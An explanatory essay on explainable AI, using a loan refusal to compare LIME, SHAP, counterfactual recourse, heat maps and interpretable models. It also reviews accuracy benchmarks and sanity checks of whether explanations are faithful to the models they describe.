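# Explainable AI as a technical and a normative problem: what courts, regulators and clinicians need to know about black-box decisions

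## What people mean when they ask for an AI system to be explained

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Most of it concerns machine learning, in which a computer derives a model from past examples. The model is a mathematical rule that turns inputs, such as a person's income and debts, into a prediction or a score. Nobody writes the rule by hand, and it can contain millions of adjustable numbers.

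Engineers and lawyers have tended to want different things from an explanation. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) observed that machine learning researchers had mostly cared about debugging and about approximations that show programmers which inputs matter. Legal and ethical scholars wanted to know whether a decision was lawful, how to contest it and who was liable for it.

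### A refused loan and a risk score

Suppose a bank's model turns down a woman's loan application. Edwards and Veale (2018) point out in *Enslaving the Algorithm* that she cannot easily find out whether someone entered her data wrongly or how she could improve her chances next time. It is even harder for her to prove that the system is illegally discriminating against her. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the bank could answer the question about next time by telling her that it refused because she earns £30,000 and would have made the loan if she earned £45,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ in the input for the output to change. It is useful to her if she can earn more, but she cannot learn from it whether £45,000 is a reasonable threshold.

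If she sues, a judge has to decide whether the bank broke the law, and her own file may not be enough to settle this. Edwards and Veale point out that most bias in these systems is inadvertent, and that it may only become visible when someone looks at all the applicants together. So the judge may need refusal rates for different groups, and the bank's reasons for using its inputs, more than a detailed explanation of her refusal.

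A regulator has to decide whether a bank may use a model. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations, and those in finance described the internal audits that regulations require. Auditors check that the model is conceptually sound, that it keeps working after launch, and that its past predictions match what happened. They may also change the inputs slightly, because a score that jumps when income changes by a few pounds suggests the model is unstable. Developers in the same interviews wanted to know why a model did badly on certain cases and which inputs they could drop. One data scientist whose model had 60 inputs wondered whether five would work as well.

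A doctor whose software puts a patient's risk of kidney failure over the next two days at 30% might ask whether it used this morning's blood test or last week's, whether the score allows for the drug the patient stopped yesterday, and how often it is wrong about patients this old. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, class clinicians as expert users because the prediction is not about them, but they may be legally and morally responsible for what they do with it. Many of their questions are not about the model's inner workings. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, a report on a 2022 panel, suggests that mathematical detail may help developers, while doctors and patients often want to know that someone has tested the model properly and that it behaves reliably.

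### Why people cannot follow some models

A black box is a model whose path from input to output people cannot follow, because it is too complex or because someone keeps it secret. Analyses of the idea usually start with Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*. According to Goodman and Flaxman's summary in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016), Burrell distinguished three barriers: deliberate concealment, gaps in technical literacy, and a mismatch between how machine learning works and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

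With concealment, the applicant cannot follow the bank's model, even if it is only a ten-line table, because the bank will not show it to her. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, report two standard excuses for concealment, trade secrecy and the risk that applicants who knew the criteria would "game" them and win loans they should not get. They accept that both concerns are sometimes real, but argue against taking either at face value, since a decision-maker can also use secrecy to hide errors and bias.

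Even if the bank publishes everything, an applicant who cannot read code still faces a gap in literacy. Complexity can also prevent the people who built the model from understanding it. Training adjusts a great many numbers at once to reduce the model's errors on past cases, and nothing in that procedure ties any one number to an idea a person would recognise. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, notes that some models have up to a trillion of these numbers, far too many for anyone to trace. The border between literacy and complexity is therefore blurred. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that people competent to understand a system in principle may be unable to do so in practice, purely because of its size.

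According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Burrell drew these distinctions because different forms of opacity need different remedies. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) pairs secrecy with legislation that pushes decision-makers towards open source systems, and poor literacy with better education and independent experts who can advise the people affected. Only complexity is a problem for XAI research. Hiring explanation specialists does not address the opacity that results when a bank chooses to keep its scoring table secret.

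*Data over dialogue* (2025), which is about medicine, considers only the opacity that comes from complexity, on the ground that complexity is distinctive of several powerful designs common in medical systems. Cofone and Strandburg think the importance of complexity is often overstated, because a firm can disclose a good deal about even a very complex model, including the characteristics of its training data and its error rates for different groups. They are surely right about the refused applicant, since secrecy stops her long before complexity does.

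### Some terms, applied to the loan

An *interpretable model* is simple enough for a trained person to follow directly. For example, a lender might use a table to score applicants, adding two points for five years in the same job and subtracting three for a missed payment, and approve anyone who reaches six.

Where the model is a black box, the bank can instead offer a *post hoc explanation*, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. A second program might alter the woman's application thousands of times, record how the score changes, and report that income mattered most. *Fidelity* is how closely the explanation matches what the model does. Boris Babic of the University of Toronto illustrated the danger of low fidelity at the panel that the Schwartz Reisman Institute reported. In his example, a judge denies a prisoner parole, and the court clerk explains that the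 prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. That explanation might fit every refusal on the clerk's list and still have nothing to do with how the judge decided.

A *justification* gives reasons why a decision is right or permissible by some standard, whether or not those reasons describe how the decision was made. The bank would justify its decision by showing that borrowers earning £30,000 often default on loans of this size and that the law lets it consider income. People often mix explanation and justification. Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues (2024) observe in *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI* that doctors sometimes reach a diagnosis partly by intuition, then construct an account for the patient that matches the decision to valid reasoning.

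*Contestation* means disputing a decision with someone who has the power to change it, as when the applicant shows a loan manager that the bank left out her second salary. *Validation* means testing a system's performance on cases it was not built on, ideally where people will use it. A bank could run its model on last year's borrowers, none of whom were in the training data, and compare the predictions with what they repaid.

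### Two questions

The technical question is how the model reached a given output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, use credit scoring to distinguish a general form of this question from a particular one. Before any decision, a lender can describe what sorts of data the system takes in and what the score is for. The lender can say which of the applicant's details counted, and how heavily, only after the decision has been made.

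The normative question is what account of a decision is adequate, for whom and for what purpose. A complete answer to the technical question can leave this open, as a simulation by Goodman and Flaxman shows. They generated sets of 500 imaginary borrowers, some white and some not, each with a 95% chance of repaying. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple model that estimates a probability, to these data. They then applied a cautious rule of lending only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the applicant's chance of repaying was above 90%. A confidence interval is the range of values that the data reasonably support, and it widens when there are fewer examples.

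White borrowers always got their loans, but non-white borrowers got none whenever they made up less than 30% of the population. For a group with 450 people in the data, the lower end of the interval is about 93%, which meets the bank's threshold. For a group of 50, it is about 84%, so the bank rejects everyone in the group.

The bank's decision is transparent. It refused the applicant because it had fewer past cases of non-white borrowers and so was less sure of them. A counterfactual explanation with perfect fidelity is also available, namely that a white applicant would have got the loan. It is less clear whether the bank may refuse her on this basis. The bank could argue that it is only being prudent about risks it knows little about. The applicant could reply that she is as likely to repay as anyone, that she cannot add people like herself to the bank's records, and that the policy perpetuates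 itself because the bank never sees how the people it refuses would have repaid. Her case looks stronger, but it rests on fairness and law, so more detail about the model would not settle the dispute.

McDermid and colleagues give a general reason for the gap, which is that XAI methods are descriptive. These methods can show that a model puts a large weight on some input, and the weight is large because it made predictions more accurate in training. The people who made the choices during development have to supply good reasons for relying on that input.

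The technical question still matters. Menon and colleagues mention an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the background of the photograph. Its developers might have been content with its accuracy until someone looked at what it was using. Goodman and Flaxman themselves hold that any adequate explanation must at least relate inputs to predictions, so that people can ask whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan for a member of a minority. On that view, the technical answer is a minimum, and it is often the evidence that an argument about fairness has to rest on.

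### How the technical question came to dominate

The term XAI became common largely because of DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. Its 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, described how the problem arose as AI improved. Early AI systems reasoned in logical steps and could print a trace of them, but they performed poorly in the real world. The machine learning models that replaced them worked better but were harder to explain. DARPA wanted more explainable models without much loss of performance, and suggested three routes. Researchers could alter neural networks so that they learned more explainable features, develop interpretable models, or probe a black box from outside to infer a simpler approximation of it.

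DARPA's explainable AI programme began work in May 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes eleven teams building models and interfaces and one team studying the psychology of explanation. The planned end product, according to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* programme page, was a library of software modules. The programme also planned experiments on whether explanations helped users to perform a task and to trust the system appropriately. Those users were people such as an intelligence analyst sifting recommendations or an operator directing an autonomous vehicle. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) specified that the user would be an expert in the subject matter, and added that explanations need not be tailored to the user's expertise. That is a sensible choice for a military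 customer, but it leaves out the person affected by a decision, who has no task to perform and may simply want to object.

Lawyers brought the person affected by a decision into the discussion. In 2016 Goodman and Flaxman wrote that the European Union's new General Data Protection Regulation would "effectively create" a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied that it gave people only a limited right to be informed about how a system works. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, conceded that no single provision is called a right to explanation but denied that the right was illusory. Much of this dispute was about which form of the technical question the law requires a company to answer. Some participants questioned the focus on explanation. SCL's *Automated decisions based on profiling* (2018), a commentary for technology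 lawyers, argued that all sides were missing a broader duty of accountability. Edwards and Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", the mistaken belief that a right to explanation solves the problem, even when explanations are too hard to obtain or too little help in challenging a decision.

Meanwhile, explanation tools such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output, spread mainly among the people who build models. In the interviews by Bhatt and colleagues, the people who looked at the explanations were overwhelmingly engineers and data scientists, usually checking a model before launch. Organisations hesitated to show explanations to anyone else because the explanations often clashed with the judgement of experts in the field, and because some kinds risked leaking private data. Many firms also had no settled idea of why they wanted an explanation. Most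 of the interviewed organisations that already used such tools belonged to a body that promotes good practice in AI, so practice elsewhere may have been worse.

Toolkits and guidelines have since come into wider use but still fit particular products and fields poorly, according to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of practitioners. Writing for outsiders remains hard. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) asked 194 participants in a graduate course to explain an AI device that screens eye photographs for damage from diabetes. Most could run the explanation software competently, but most produced pages that nurses and patients could not have used. Stricter enforcement of a written policy improved compliance but did little for quality. These developers had no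 special training in the task, and neither do most people who do it at work. Nahar and colleagues also report that end users, when researchers ask them, tend not to want technical detail. They would rather know that a model is in use, what data it draws on, and whether an outside party has audited it.

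## How explanation methods work on a credit decision

The main explanation methods are easiest to compare on a model small enough to write out in full. Suppose the bank's model estimates an applicant's risk of default from two yes/no inputs: whether she has a low income and whether she has ever missed a payment. The bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 30%.

| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
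|---|---|---|
| Income not low | 10% | 20% |
| Low income | 20% | 60% |

The applicant has a low income and a missed payment, so the model puts her risk at 60% and the bank refuses her. Each factor adds 10 points to the risk on its own, but 40 if the other is already present. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it makes the refusal awkward to explain because there is no single answer to how much low income matters. We assume for now that nobody outside the bank can see the table, so an explanation program can only submit applications and read off the scores, as it would with a black box.

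### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME), which approximates a complicated model near one case with a simple one. LIME starts from the applicant's data and makes many randomly altered copies. It runs each copy through the bank's model and gives it a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. Then it fits a linear model, in which each input adds or subtracts a fixed amount, to the weighted results. In symbols, it looks for the linear model g that minimises

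Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with w(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

Here f(z) is the bank's score for copy z, D is the copy's distance from the applicant, and σ, the kernel width, sets how fast the copy's weight falls as D grows. Whoever runs LIME chooses σ and the maximum number of inputs to list. The output is a feature attribution, a list of inputs with a number for each.

The example has only four possible copies, counting the unaltered one. If LIME tries each equally often and halves a copy's weight for each altered input, the best-fitting line starts at a risk of about −3% and adds 30 percentage points for low income and 30 for the missed payment. The line puts the applicant at 57%, close to the true 60%, but gives someone with neither factor an impossible negative risk.

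Those scores of 30 depend on the kernel width. If all four copies count equally, each factor gets 25 points. If the weight falls so steeply that the copy with both inputs altered hardly counts, each gets nearly 40. No fact about the bank's model makes one width correct. With more inputs, LIME can try only a sample of the possible copies, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in fitting these explanations.

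LIME assumes that the model is roughly linear near the case. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that when it is not, there may be no faithful linear explanation, and they suggest measuring how well the explanation fits the model and showing this to the user. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) point out in *Justifiability and AI* that a straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere, so one applicant's numbers do not carry over to the next. For an applicant with neither factor, LIME with a narrow kernel would give each factor about 10 points, compared with nearly 40 for the refused woman.

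### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017) set out SHapley Additive exPlanations (SHAP) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The method uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and a starting score. SHAP therefore requires a person or group to supply the starting score, which LIME does not explicitly require.

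Start with a reference person who has neither factor and a risk of 10%. Now switch the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time. If income goes first, the risk rises from 10% to 20% and then, with the missed payment, to 60%, so income gets 10 points and the missed payment 40. If the missed payment goes first, the shares are the other way round. SHAP averages over the possible orders, which gives each factor 25 points. The general formula for the share of input i, out of n inputs, is

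φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half, so income gets ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 20) = 25.

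Lundberg and Lee argue that, among methods that explain a score by adding up one number per input, only this formula has three properties they consider desirable. First, the numbers add up to the applicant's exact score, here 10 + 25 + 25 = 60. Second, an absent input gets zero. Third, if the bank changes its model so that a factor makes at least as much difference as before in every combination, that factor's number does not fall. LIME with its usual weights can lack the first property, as it did above when it put the applicant at 57%. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's procedure yields Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights, which force the line through both the starting score and the applicant's score.

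These properties do not determine which reference person to use. Suppose the reference person has the same low income as the applicant but has never missed a payment, and so has a risk of 20%. Income then gets 0 points, because switching it to the applicant's value changes nothing, and the missed payment gets 40. Both sets of numbers are correct. The first compares the applicant with someone who has a higher income and a better payment record, while the second compares her with someone who earns as little as she does. A bank that does not want to tell customers that it marks them down for low incomes could choose the second reference and accurately report that income contributed nothing.

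In the standard version of SHAP, the starting score is the model's average prediction over a set of people, which someone has to choose. If half of them have neither factor and half have only a low income, the starting score is 15%, and SHAP attributes 12.5 points to income and 32.5 to the missed payment. Lundberg and Lee say of DeepLIFT, a related method for neural networks, that the user chooses the reference value and that it should represent a typical, uninformative background. Someone has to judge what is typical for a loan applicant, because the mathematics does not determine it.

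SHAP also has to fill in values for the inputs it leaves out. A common shortcut is to draw them from other people's records as if the inputs were unrelated, which can combine the applicant's salary with someone else's mortgage. The number of input sets in the formula doubles with each added input, so a model with 60 inputs has more than a billion billion. Practical versions therefore estimate the answer from a sample of these sets or use the structure of a particular kind of model to simplify the calculation.

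The 25 points attributed to each factor do not predict how the applicant's risk would change if she removed one factor and kept the other, because they are an average that includes the case where the other factor is absent. With a better income, her risk would fall from 60% to 20% and she would get the loan. But she might subtract 25 points from 60%, get 35%, and wrongly conclude that she would still be refused.

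### Counterfactual search and recourse

Counterfactual search answers that question directly. In the version by Wachter and colleagues, the program looks for an altered application x′ that is close to the real one, x, and that brings the model's score to a target y′. It minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

and raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. The user supplies the target and the distance measure d. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies across people and adding up the results, which tends to leave most inputs alone. The output is one or more altered applications. For the refused woman there are two equally small changes, since her risk falls to 20% if her income is not low and also if she has no missed payment. Removing either factor is enough. No reference person is involved, and the explanation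 is short, which is part of its appeal to lawyers (the EU's highest court has since commented on explanations of this kind).

A counterfactual explanation depends on the distance measure, much as a SHAP explanation depends on the reference person. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict first-year law school grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score, then looked for the smallest changes that would have given each student an average prediction. For one black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, both distance measures they tried changed the student's race to white. The plain measure also raised the grade average to 5.3, on a scale that normally stops at about 4, and left the exam score almost the same. The measure adjusted for how much each input varies kept the grade average at 3.3 and raised the exam score to 33.5.

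The change to race in the last counterfactual is evidence that the network's prediction depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the prediction was independent of race. The counterfactuals for white students in the same experiment left race unchanged, although the network was using it. A bank therefore cannot show that its model doesn't discriminate by producing a counterfactual that mentions only income.

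A person cannot always make the change a counterfactual describes, even if it is small. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines *recourse* as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs within their control. The paper's program searches a list of actions the person could take and finds the least difficult one that would flip the decision. The list excludes changes to some inputs, such as age, and lets others change in only one direction, since a person can gain a doctorate but not lose it. If the bank's input is whether the applicant has *ever* missed a payment, it can go from no to yes but never back, so only the income counterfactual, of her two, is recourse.

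She could lose even that if the bank became more cautious. If it refused anyone whose risk was above 15%, a higher income would bring her risk down only to 20%, and the bank would still refuse her for as long as it kept the model. Ustun and colleagues point out that this can happen even with transparent models. For linear models, their program can prove that a person has no recourse. An ordinary counterfactual search cannot prove this, because it may suggest an impossible change even when a possible one exists. When there is recourse, the program can list several options. In their made-up example, a refused applicant could cut her credit cards from five to three, reduce her debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account.

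Which counterfactual change is easiest to make depends on the applicant. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that one person may find it easier to save and another to find a better-paid job. Lenders rarely know which, and the applicant may only discover how hard a change is by trying it. Counterfactual search also usually treats inputs as independent. If the applicant moved to a better-paid job, a real model might give her a lower score because she had just started it. Wachter and colleagues chose this simplification deliberately, partly because accurate causal models are hard to build and partly because one use of a counterfactual is to spot mistakes in the data. An applicant who learns that a missed payment was decisive, but who never missed one, immediately has a reason to complain.

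A counterfactual that an applicant cannot act on may still be useful in a dispute. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, gives the example of a 55-year-old applicant who would have got the loan at 50. This counterfactual could support a claim of age discrimination.

### Heat maps for images

LIME can also explain decisions about images, and other methods are designed specifically for images. Suppose the "low income" entry came from a neural network that classifies a photograph of the applicant's payslip. A heat map, or saliency map, colours each part of the photograph according to how much it affected the network's output. One common method calculates, for each pixel, how much the "low income" score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and colours the pixels with the largest effect. It requires the image, the category to explain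 and access to the network's internal calculations. It also assumes that the effects of tiny changes reliably indicate which parts of the image mattered to the output.

LIME needs no access to the network's internals. It divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels, greys out different combinations, and fits its linear model to the results. The user then sees the patches that counted most towards "low income". This method assumes that the network responded to something in a particular part of the photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, which no selection of patches could explain. LIME would fail in the same way if the payslip network were responding to the yellow tint of a cheap phone camera.

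The bank would have good reason to be suspicious if the map highlighted the employer's logo, but even if it highlighted the box with the monthly pay, the applicant could not tell whether the network had read £900 or £2,900. Rudin illustrates this objection with a photograph of a husky. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly the same because such maps tend to highlight edges whatever the category. A demonstration that shows only the map for the correct label can therefore make a network look sensible even if it is always wrong. Some medical software overlays such maps on scans for doctors to read.

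None of these methods helps decide whether the bank should count a missed payment from years ago, or whether 30% is the right cutoff for lending. If the bank raised its threshold to 70%, the woman would get her loan, but her SHAP numbers would stay the same.

### Rudin's alternative

In the two-input example, the bank could print the table instead of using these explanation methods. It could also give applicants its single rule, which is to refuse anyone with both a low income and a missed payment. The rule is exact and needs no reference person or kernel width, and applicants can see from it that removing either factor would be enough to avoid refusal.

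Rudin thinks organisations should generally use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched a black box everywhere could replace it, so a separate, simpler explanation has to be wrong somewhere. People cannot easily tell where, although researchers have ways of testing this. An interpretable model avoids the problem because it is its own explanation. Rudin does not claim that such a model has to be tiny. A lender might refuse applicants who have a short credit history and at least one bad past debt, or at least four bad past debts, or a recent late payment and a high proportion of late accounts. Even if the list had hundreds of rules, a refused applicant would need to see only one that applied to her.

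Finding a good short model is a harder computing problem than training a black box. Rudin's group looks for the model that minimises

(share of past cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model)

With λ set to 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, it produced a list of three rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years, using age, sex and the number of past offences. Rudin reports that the list is as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts that draws on more than 130 factors. The longer COMPAS form also leaves more room for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all forms will contain at least one error.

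In 2018 FICO, the American credit-scoring company, ran a contest that required entrants to build a black-box model to predict default and then explain it. Rudin's group entered an interpretable model instead and won one of the prizes. According to Rudin, the interpretable and black-box approaches performed equally well on FICO's data.

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect such results. Many different models usually predict a limited set of past cases about equally well. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set and reasons that if the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can understand. This seems plausible for a loan file with a few dozen meaningful entries, but the argument doesn't guarantee such a model. Babic and colleagues reply that an equally good simple model can be very hard to find and in some cases may not exist.

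Simple models can also miss interactions between factors. The additive models that Rudin favours for credit learn a separate curve for each input and add the results. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes them as a broad family that includes linear models and points-based scoring tables. If an additive model worked with the logarithm of the odds, as logistic regression does, and matched the first three entries in the bank's table, it would put the applicant's risk at 36%. The true figure is 60%. Designers can fix this by adding a term for the pair of factors, but that gives people more to read. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) also points out that different sets of curves can give the same predictions. If income and missed payments tend to go together, it may be impossible to tell from the data how much of the risk belongs to each curve, and the applicant's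 answer would again depend on a choice she cannot see.

### Whether accuracy suffers

Rudin calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and makes the claim most strongly for tabular data, meaning rows and columns with meaningful entries, such as a loan file. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven additive models with seven commonly used models on twenty tabular datasets and similarly found no strict trade-off.

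For years the most accurate models for tabular data were mostly tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. Tabular foundation models have now overtaken them. These are large neural networks, trained in advance, that predict a new case from a set of past cases without further training. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 51 prediction tasks, chosen from 1,053 datasets. In the October 2026 ranking that *Thinking in Depth* (2026) reports, the best foundation model had an average rank of 4.3 among 37 methods, and the best tree ensemble 15.7.

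*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compares old and new methods on four collections of datasets. The table gives the average percentage of cases that each method classified correctly. The explainable boosting machine is an additive model, CatBoost is a tree ensemble, TabICLv2 is a foundation model, and TICL³ is a new method that the paper presents as interpretable.

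| Method | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| CatBoost | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| TICL³ | 85.6 | 87.7 | 81.7 | 83.3 |
| TabICLv2 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |

The additive model is within two points of CatBoost on every collection and slightly ahead on one, so Rudin's claim holds up fairly well against the black boxes of 2018. The additive model trails the foundation model by 1.4 to 5.1 points. Logistic regression, which Rudin also named as a simple method that often does as well as complex ones, trails by 6 to 11. A three-point gap means 300 more wrong predictions for a bank with 10,000 applications.

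These figures may not apply to a bank, for two reasons. Eisenberg and colleagues trained each method on at most 1,600 cases, and a large lender has far more. They also used each dataset unchanged, while Rudin's argument is partly about what happens when people can improve the data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, Rudin found that algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team made larger gains when it could see what a model was doing and correct errors in the records.

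Average scores also hide large differences between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compared models by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On one dataset logistic regression scored 0.70 and a tree ensemble 0.72. On another they scored 0.36 and 0.97, but a single decision tree, which people can also follow if it is small enough, scored 0.93. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes/no predictions such as whether a borrower will default. They also could not reliably predict from a dataset's characteristics which method would do best. If a bank tries one simple model and finds it inaccurate, that doesn't show it needs a black box, because another interpretable model may do better.

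Some researchers are now trying to make the foundation models themselves easier to follow. TICL³ uses one to find past cases that resemble the applicant, then fits a linear model for her to make the prediction. It comes within 0.3 to 1.6 points of TabICLv2. However, Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that its numbers explain only the final linear score, not how the system chose the similar cases. I would call TICL³ partly interpretable at best, because an applicant could learn that her age had a weight of zero even though it helped determine whom the system compared her with.

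KernelICL, from *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), predicts by taking a weighted vote of past cases and shows the weights. In its developers' tests on 55 datasets, it averaged 82.9%, against 83.3% for the foundation model it came from. Eisenberg and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, found gaps of 0.5 to 4.6 points, but they compared KernelICL with a newer foundation model, which may account for some of the difference.

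Rudin proposed banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. This looks easier to defend, since a regulator could see whether a bank would lose half a point of accuracy or five by using an interpretable model, and ask whether the difference justified the black box.

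The case for interpretable models is weaker for images and text. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks brought major gains in image recognition and that a short list of pixels would explain nothing. The proposed alternative is a network that classifies images by comparison. During training it picks out typical parts of images, such as the head or throat of a particular species of sparrow. It then classifies a new photograph by adding up how closely parts of the photograph resemble these examples. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the black-box networks they were built from. Their explanations are part of the calculation, but the network also learns its own measure of resemblance, so a person can see which parts it matched without knowing why it scored them as similar.

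Babic and colleagues doubt that the interpretable approach can be extended to large models trained on text or images. They argue from the nature of the data and do not measure how much accuracy would be lost. They suggest that whether a simple model can match a complex one depends partly on whether a few quantities can capture what matters in the data. In a loan file, people have already extracted many of these quantities by recording income, debts and missed payments, but nobody has done this for a photograph of a payslip or a letter explaining why a payment was late.

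## Whether a computed explanation is true of the model

A bank can use LIME or SHAP correctly and still mislead an applicant about how its model works. The obvious check is to compare the explanation with the model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a measure for this comparison, called local loss, for explanations that, like LIME's, replace the model with a simple rule in a region around one case. Local loss is the share of cases in that region on which the rule and the model disagree. If the rule disagrees with the bank's model about 10 of 100 similar applicants, the local loss is 10%.

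A local loss of zero may mean little. If the region contains only the applicant, the rule "refuse" matches the model perfectly, but she learns nothing from it. SHAP does not fit the definition, because its numbers do not correspond to any clear region or rule. Researchers could check those numbers directly only if they knew how much each input contributed, and they have no independent record of that for a black box.

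Researchers mostly use indirect tests to check whether an explanation is true of the model. In one, they start from a blurred photograph and restore its pixels in the order a heat map ranks them. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the model's prediction should rise quickly if the ranking is faithful. In another, they deliberately break the model and see whether the explanation changes.

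### Heat maps from broken networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the second kind of test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took image classifiers, including a large one trained on everyday photographs, and replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output, recomputing the heat maps at each stage. They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise more than 95% of the wrong labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its heat maps should differ from those of a properly trained one.

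Plain gradients, the pixel-by-pixel method described earlier, passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which works from the last layer of image features in the network. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals, failed, as did its combination with GradCAM. The maps from these two methods stayed almost the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised, and they looked very like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a photograph without using a model or training data. If a heat map would look the same had the diagnoses been assigned to CT scans at random, it cannot explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

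Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several stages of randomisation, but the signs, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against "bird", lost their correlation with the original almost at once. A person judging the maps by eye would probably have found them convincing both before and after randomisation.

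The problem also arises with data other than images. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained one classifier on real breast cancer diagnoses and another on random ones. The first was right on 96% of new cases and the second on 36%, yet their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later made the verdicts on particular methods less certain by showing that the results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. Researchers still use the check, and some methods still do badly on it. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), one method's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the researchers randomised the last three layers of a network.

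The choice of similarity measure also matters. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a test on medical images in which maps from a fully randomised network had a similarity of 0.963 to the originals by one common measure, which looks like a clear failure. However, the top tenth of image patches overlapped by only 0.109, roughly what chance would produce. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats the check as necessary but not sufficient, which seems right, since a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent what they do.

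### How often explanations disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One had seen two explanations disagree on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against refusing a loan. Almost all ignored differences in the raw numbers, because LIME and SHAP use different scales. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and in which direction each one pushed the prediction.

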